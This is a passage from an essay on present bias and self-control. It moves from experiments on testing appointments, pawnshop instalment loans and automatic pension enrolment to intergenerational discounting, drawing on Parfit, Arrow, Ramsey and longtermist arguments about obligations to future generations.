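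The researchers offered other men an ordinary appointment, with a phone call two days beforehand and no penalty for missing it. About two-thirds of them made one, and testing rose by 16 percentage points, twice the effect of the stake. Offering both raised it by 18 points, hardly more than the appointment alone. Appointments worked more than twice as well for men who had wanted the commitment device as for men who hadn't, which suggests that the men asking for help with self-control could use it, but that a financial stake was a poor way to provide it.

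Derksen and colleagues think an appointment works partly as a social commitment, because a staff member is expecting the patient. In that way it resembles Duke's loss limit at the poker table. The appointment also helped as a reminder. Men without appointments had almost stopped coming for tests about two weeks after recruitment, while those with appointments kept coming. A reminder would help Night Jerry less, since he hasn't forgotten that he has to get up.

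### Choosing a plan and having one imposed

If people don't recognise that they need a commitment, an optional one will miss many of those it could help. DiTraglia and colleagues tested this with about 4,500 pawnshop borrowers in Mexico City. The standard loan there lasts three months and has no payment schedule. A borrower who fails to repay loses the pawned item, usually gold worth more than the loan, along with any payments already made. Borrowers put their chance of repaying at 92% on average, but 44% of loans ended in default.

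One group of borrowers got the standard loan. Another had to repay in three monthly instalments, with a 2% fee on any late instalment, and a third group could choose between the two contracts. The compulsory instalments reduced defaults by 7.7 percentage points and borrowers' costs by 19%, late fees included. Yet only 11% of those with a choice picked the instalments.

The researchers compared the three groups to estimate how instalments affected people who would have refused them. Instalments saved these borrowers an average of 192 pesos, slightly more than they saved borrowers as a whole. Estimates for different kinds of borrower suggested that instalments would raise costs for only about 1% of the refusers. Impatience doesn't explain the refusals either, since a borrower would have needed a discount rate of more than 1,000% to prefer the standard loan.

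DiTraglia and colleagues suspect that borrowers are overconfident. A borrower who is sure he will get his gold back sees no reason to accept late fees. That fits the low take-up, but the evidence is incomplete, because neither overconfidence nor present bias, as the researchers measured them, predicted who chose the instalments. Their evidence about the lenders is stronger. Lenders profit from defaults and would have earned 12–19% less per borrower with the instalment plan. No pawnshop in the city offered such a plan outside the experiment.

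### Automatic saving

Duke lists automatic transfers from pay into a retirement account among her Ulysses contracts, because the trouble of cancelling one should make the saver stop and think. She has in mind workers who set up the transfer themselves, but many employers do it for them. That is more like the compulsory instalments, except that workers can leave. UCLA Anderson Review cites figures from the investment company Vanguard showing that nearly 60% of workplace plans enrol new employees automatically. In three-quarters of those plans, at least 90% of employees stay in.

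Most automatically enrolled employees stay because they never stop to think about it, so the method probably succeeds for nearly the opposite of Duke's reason. This is an advantage because it works on both naive and sophisticated people, whatever their mood when tempted.

But the number of people who stay in a plan doesn't show how much they will have at 70. They may spend the money when they change jobs, or borrow more in the meantime. The automatic rate may also be too low. Mexican employers must pay 6.5% of a worker's salary into a pension, and Robalino and colleagues report that this will replace less than 30% of the salary in retirement. Planners usually aim for about 75%. More than 99.5% of account holders add nothing of their own in a given year, so the inertia that keeps people saving also keeps them at the rate set for them.

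### Matching the remedy to the decision

For a decision people make once and then leave alone, such as how much to save, an aged photograph or a letter to one's older self is cheap and does little harm. It may prompt a few people who were close to contributing to do so. A well-chosen default reaches far more people. How a plan is described may also matter more than the picture. In a field experiment that UCLA Anderson Review recounts, four times as many people agreed to save $5 a day as agreed to save $150 a month, which is the same amount.

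Night Jerry has to decide again every evening, at the hour when he cares least about the morning. He needs something that Day Guy can arrange and that requires little cooperation at midnight. The students in the sleep experiment were overconfident, so staking a lot of money is risky unless he has kept similar promises before. An early appointment with a friend is safer, because if he breaks it he'll be a little embarrassed but won't lose money. A timer that turns off the television at eleven wouldn't even require him to resist temptation, but someone who also reads in bed, as Kirsch does, would need another for the lamp.

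## From tomorrow morning to future generations

Duke's passage on Night Jerry goes no further into the future than retirement, and the person who suffers is always Jerry himself. When she visited TheStreet, a financial news site, she likewise looked ahead only to her own old age, describing planning for what "75-year-old Annie" will need rather than buying a Lamborghini. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, mainly concerns people who will live long after everyone now alive has died. Economists and philosophers have connected the neglect of one's future self with the neglect of future generations, and Duke has come closer to discussing the latter in later conversations.

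### Duke's later conversations

In her 2023 conversation with Hershfield, Duke compared the British philosopher Derek Parfit's view of a life to a string of paper dolls, each slightly different but joined at the arms. She said her high-school self feels in some ways like a different person. Hershfield thought that a collection of separate selves describes identity better than a single unchanging one, with a person's core moral traits connecting them. Duke also asked whether only humans can imagine time beyond their own lifetimes. He said yes, and added that doing so can be terrifying, but they didn't discuss what anyone owes to future generations.

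In February 2025, Duke extended the idea to climate policy in a conversation with Bina Venkataraman, a journalist who had advised the Obama White House on climate change. Duke saw two obstacles. Politicians have different time horizons, since House members face voters every two years, senators every six, and a second-term president never again. Voters may be unable to picture the world in 20 or 50 years, or may picture it and still care more about the present. Venkataraman said she had at first naively expected people to act once they had the data, such as maps showing whose homes would lie in a flood zone in 15 years. She later blamed much of the problem on elections and quarterly earnings reports, which reward short-term results. She rejected the idea that people care only about immediate gratification, because the major religions all teach some concern for future generations.

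Even so, both kept returning to the individual. Duke described brain scans suggesting that people imagine their future selves much as they imagine someone else, and remarked that she wasn't "even talking about people who don't exist yet". Venkataraman also set future generations aside at that point. Many of their examples, such as raising a house on stilts or saving through an account that offers lottery prizes, can benefit the person who acts. The clearest exception was Venkataraman's closing advice to spend some of one's life on a "shared heirloom", such as a park or library that will outlast the people who make it, since someone who cared only about their own later selves would have little reason to start one.

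### A formula made for generations

Economists applied the β-δ formula to generations before they applied it to individuals. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, used it for a nation deciding how much to save, with β measuring how much each generation cares about its successors. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, quote Phelps and Pollak's definition of perfect altruism. A perfectly altruistic generation weighs its own consumption against the next generation's as it would weigh the consumption of any two consecutive later generations, which means that β equals 1. When β is below 1, a generation favours itself over all later ones.

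Jerry's numbers apply here unchanged. Suppose grandparents leave something that will give the parents 10 units of enjoyment if they use it up, or the children 12 if the parents pass it on. With β at 0.7 and δ at 1, the grandparents compare 7 with 8.4, so they want the parents to pass it on. The parents compare 10 with 8.4, so they use it up. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) that "no one generation controls the future", so each has to guess what the next will do with whatever it receives.

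Laibson's 1997 article *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* replaced the generations with one person's successive selves, who play a game against one another. In the acknowledgements, he blames any mistakes on his "t – 1 period self", just as Morning Guy blames Night Guy.

The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but β means something different. Jerry breaks his own plan at midnight, while the parents break only the plan their own parents made. They are perhaps selfish, but they haven't changed their minds, and they may have wanted to use up the inheritance all along.

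A β below 1 can also come from generosity toward descendants. Fels and Zeckhauser consider people who care about their descendants' whole welfare, including the descendants' own concern for those who follow. Suppose each generation gives its children's welfare half the weight of its own enjoyment, and its grandchildren's welfare a quarter. The children's welfare already includes half of the grandchildren's, so the grandchildren's enjoyment gets a quarter directly and another quarter through their parents. That adds up to a half, the same as the children's. The children, however, give their own offspring only half the weight they give themselves. The family will therefore disagree about saving as it would with a β of 0.5, though nobody in it is weak-willed. Galperti and Strulovici, in *Intergenerational Pure Altruism*, derive present bias from this sort of direct concern for the welfare of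 all later generations.

### Parfit on prudence

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a philosophical reason to compare future selves with future people. He argues that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, rather than the bare fact of being the same person. These are the links of memory, intention and character between a person at one time and at another. Connectedness is part of people's reason for caring about their own future, and it weakens over the decades, so Parfit concludes that they can rationally care less about a future self to whom they are less connected.

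Parfit accepts that all of Jerry's future is equally Jerry's, but considers this objection trivial. In the same way, all of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, including, on Darwin's account, the birds outside his window, but the birds aren't entitled to as much of his estate as his children are.

This means Parfit can no longer condemn all great imprudence as irrational, so he condemns it as immoral instead. His example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The boy's attitude to the old man he will become resembles his attitude to other people, such as his friends' aged parents. It would be wrong to impose the risk of a premature and painful death on them, and Parfit thinks it is also wrong to impose it on the old man. He says that future selves, like future generations, have no vote and cannot defend themselves.

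This argument applies much better to retirement than to bedtime. Parfit says that his discount rate will seldom apply to the near future, because a person is almost as closely connected to himself next month as to himself tomorrow. Night Guy therefore can't justify staying up late by saying that he is barely connected to Morning Guy. Parfit's pattern is nearly the reverse of present bias, in which concern for the future drops most sharply right away. A thirty-year-old who neglects his pension could be doing so because of present bias, a weak connection to his older self, or both.

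Parfit also accepts an uncomfortable consequence of his view. If serious imprudence is wrong, and not merely foolish, other people have a stronger case for preventing it by force. He still sees two objections to using force. People do better to learn from their own mistakes, and outsiders find it harder to know what is a mistake.

### The case against pure time preference

Longtermists argue directly about other people, so they don't need the comparison with a future self. They reject pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, not because it is uncertain or goes to richer people. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, the philosopher William MacAskill gave the example of a hiker who drops glass on a trail, where someone will cut themselves on it in a hundred years. He argued that the delay doesn't justify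 leaving the glass there. It also doesn't seem to matter whether a genocide that kills 100,000 people will happen in 1,000 years or in 10,000. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, compares distance in time with distance in space. If suffering on the other side of the world matters as much as suffering nearby, she finds it hard to see why suffering in 300 years should matter less, provided that people today could do as much about it.

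MacAskill's case for longtermism has two further premises. The first is that there could be enormous numbers of future people, about a thousand for everyone alive today if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species. The second is that people today can make a difference to their lives. Someone who rejects pure time preference might therefore still not be a longtermist, because they doubt that anyone can predictably help people so far in the future.

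The objection to pure time preference is much older than longtermism. Arrow quotes the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". Ramsey was writing about how much a nation should save. Although his criticism resembles Duke's account of Night Jerry, it would apply equally to a nation that discounted the future at a steady rate and kept to its plans.

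Arrow replies that treating all generations alike asks too much of the present one. Suppose people now could give up a little for an investment that yields a tiny benefit every year forever. With no pure time preference, the endless benefits outweigh any finite sacrifice, so the present generation should keep giving up more. Even when every generation can invest, the required sacrifice is severe. Under Ramsey's own rule, a society should save 1/θ of its income, where θ (theta) measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Arrow cites estimates of θ of 1.5 or less, which would mean saving at least two-thirds of all income. He finds this unacceptable and tentatively proposes a pure time preference of about 1% a year.

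His argument shows that complete impartiality is very demanding, but not that people matter less because they live later. A limit on how much any generation must sacrifice would address this difficulty more directly. Arrow comes close to this at the end of the lecture, where he suggests that each generation may give its own welfare more weight than that of later generations, while treating the very distant ones alike. In economists' terms, this is roughly a β below 1 with a δ near 1. Present bias has the same pattern, but Arrow offers it as a morality that a thoughtful person could defend.

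Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that discounting benefits because they come later also affects people who are already alive. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit that a twenty-year-old will receive at sixty counts for 45% as much as the same benefit to someone who is sixty today.

### Five hundred years

Present bias poorly explains why people neglect the far future, because its effect hardly grows with distance in time. The table shows how much weight a benefit keeps under four combinations of β and δ. The second combination uses the lowest β in Reddinger's experiment, and the third uses Arrow's 1%.

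| β | δ per year | After 1 year | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.281 | 1 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 98% | 36% | 0.004% |

A person with a β of 0.7 and no other discounting would count a thousand lives in 500 years as 700 lives now. Someone with no present bias who discounts by 2% a year would count them as about a twenty-fifth of one life. The second person may go to bed on time and save enough for retirement, so curing everybody of present bias would not change how little weight he gives to people living 500 years from now.

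Present bias can still do harm over such long periods by causing delay. Suppose a society with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 could spend 10 now to produce a benefit of 100 in 500 years. It values the project at 70 minus 10, or 60, so it considers the project worthwhile. But if waiting a year reduces the benefit only to 99, the plan to start next year is worth 0.7 × (99 − 10), or 62.3. The society waits, and a year later a similar calculation leads it to wait again. Present bias could therefore explain why people who sincerely care about the far future keep putting off doing anything for it, but not why other people don't care.

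Arrow reports a 1994 questionnaire study by Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney, in which people gave returns a hundred years away only slightly more weight than returns two hundred years away. Steady discounting at 2% would have given the later returns only 13% of the weight of the earlier ones. At least between those dates, the answers look more like the top two rows of the table than the bottom two. They don't show whether patient people care more about future generations, because researchers would have to measure both in the same people.

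Governments don't always neglect the far future either. Arrow notes that rules on nuclear waste have required a very low chance of a leak within ten thousand years, which makes sense only if future harm is barely discounted.

### Where the analogy fails

Morning Jerry is the same man who enjoyed himself the night before, so he shares in the gains. He can also complain, take feeble revenge by oversleeping, or try to behave differently tonight. People in 2500 will get nothing from most of what the present generation enjoys, apart from whatever wealth and knowledge it passes on, and they can't complain to anyone responsible or retaliate.

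Generations also have no equivalent of Jerry at noon, whose plan not to stay up gives him a reason to go to bed that night. A generation that runs down a resource, like the parents who used up the inheritance, may be breaking only its predecessors' plan, and those predecessors may have used what they inherited just as freely.

People can therefore neglect future generations for reasons unrelated to self-control. The simplest is self-interest. Arrow cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that cutting carbon emissions has to be motivated by altruism, and distinguished this sharply from discounting for time. Another is a considered moral view like Arrow's own. A third is uncertainty about what will help. Greaves concedes that people are often clueless about the distant effects of what they do, and for that reason favours actions whose benefits would be hard to undo, such as international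 norms on nuclear weapons or on laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Someone who does nothing because he doubts that anything will work needs evidence that something does, which a vivid picture of his descendants won't provide.

Hershfield complained that saving is like a bad relationship, because the present self makes all the sacrifices and the future self never makes any in return. Duke wondered whether it would help to remember what one's past self had done for one's present self. Hershfield loved the idea but said that nobody had tested it. Generations could likewise remember what earlier ones did for them, and people who have inherited a clean river or a public library have some reason to pass one on. But this kind of gratitude is a motive for altruism and doesn't make that altruism a form of prudence.

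### Who may bind whom

Even a commitment device that works may be unfair to the self it restricts. Night Jerry's pleasure is real, and he could object that Day Guy has no right to forbid it. Duke told Venkataraman that eating a doughnut may be rational for someone who values pleasure enough relative to health. Hershfield thought resolving never to buy another cupcake was unfair to a future self who will eventually want one.

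The usual answer is that the long-run view, which sets β at 1, should decide. On this view, Night Jerry's pleasure counts for the full 10 but is outweighed by the next morning's suffering, which counts for 12. Staying up would be the right choice if an old friend were in town and the evening were worth 13. The long-run view removes only the extra weight Night Jerry gives himself because he is the one awake.

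That answer works when the later self has the same values and is merely tempted. Parfit describes a harder case. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists and so can't release her.

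Parfit distinguishes the landowner's case from that of Ulysses at the mast, or of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. The friend may ignore the smoker's begging because addiction, like extraordinary temptation, clouds a person's judgement, whereas the middle-aged landowner's judgement is clear. Night Jerry is somewhere in between, since the television tempts him but he knows what he is doing.

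Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit's position is inconsistent. On Parfit's account, a promise binds only the self who makes it. If the landowner is another self, the young man has signed away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her. He even suggests that if the change of self amounts to a death, she is the young man's widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

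The story may also appeal to readers partly because of the young man's politics. If a young reactionary had instead bound himself to keep the land, and in middle age wanted to give it to the peasants, many readers would hope that his wife would break her promise. Readers who feel this way are judging between two sets of ideals, and the order in which the man held them matters much less.

Beck's objection applies between generations without any theory of successive selves, because the people bound really are other people. Jon Elster made this point in *Ulysses Unbound* about whole societies, whose precommitments bind others. In Arrow's model, a generation whose investments are all reversible can decide only how much capital to hand on, and its successors decide what to do with it. It can bind them only by doing something they can't easily reverse.

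Longtermists look for such actions, but these differ in how much they leave for later people to decide. MacAskill names two broad aims, preventing extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and improving the values that guide future society. A government that prevents a catastrophe leaves its successors free to reject everything it believed. If it instead tries to make its values permanent, it binds its successors as the young Russian bound the landowner he would become, but unlike the landowner, they never had the chance to agree with those values beforehand.
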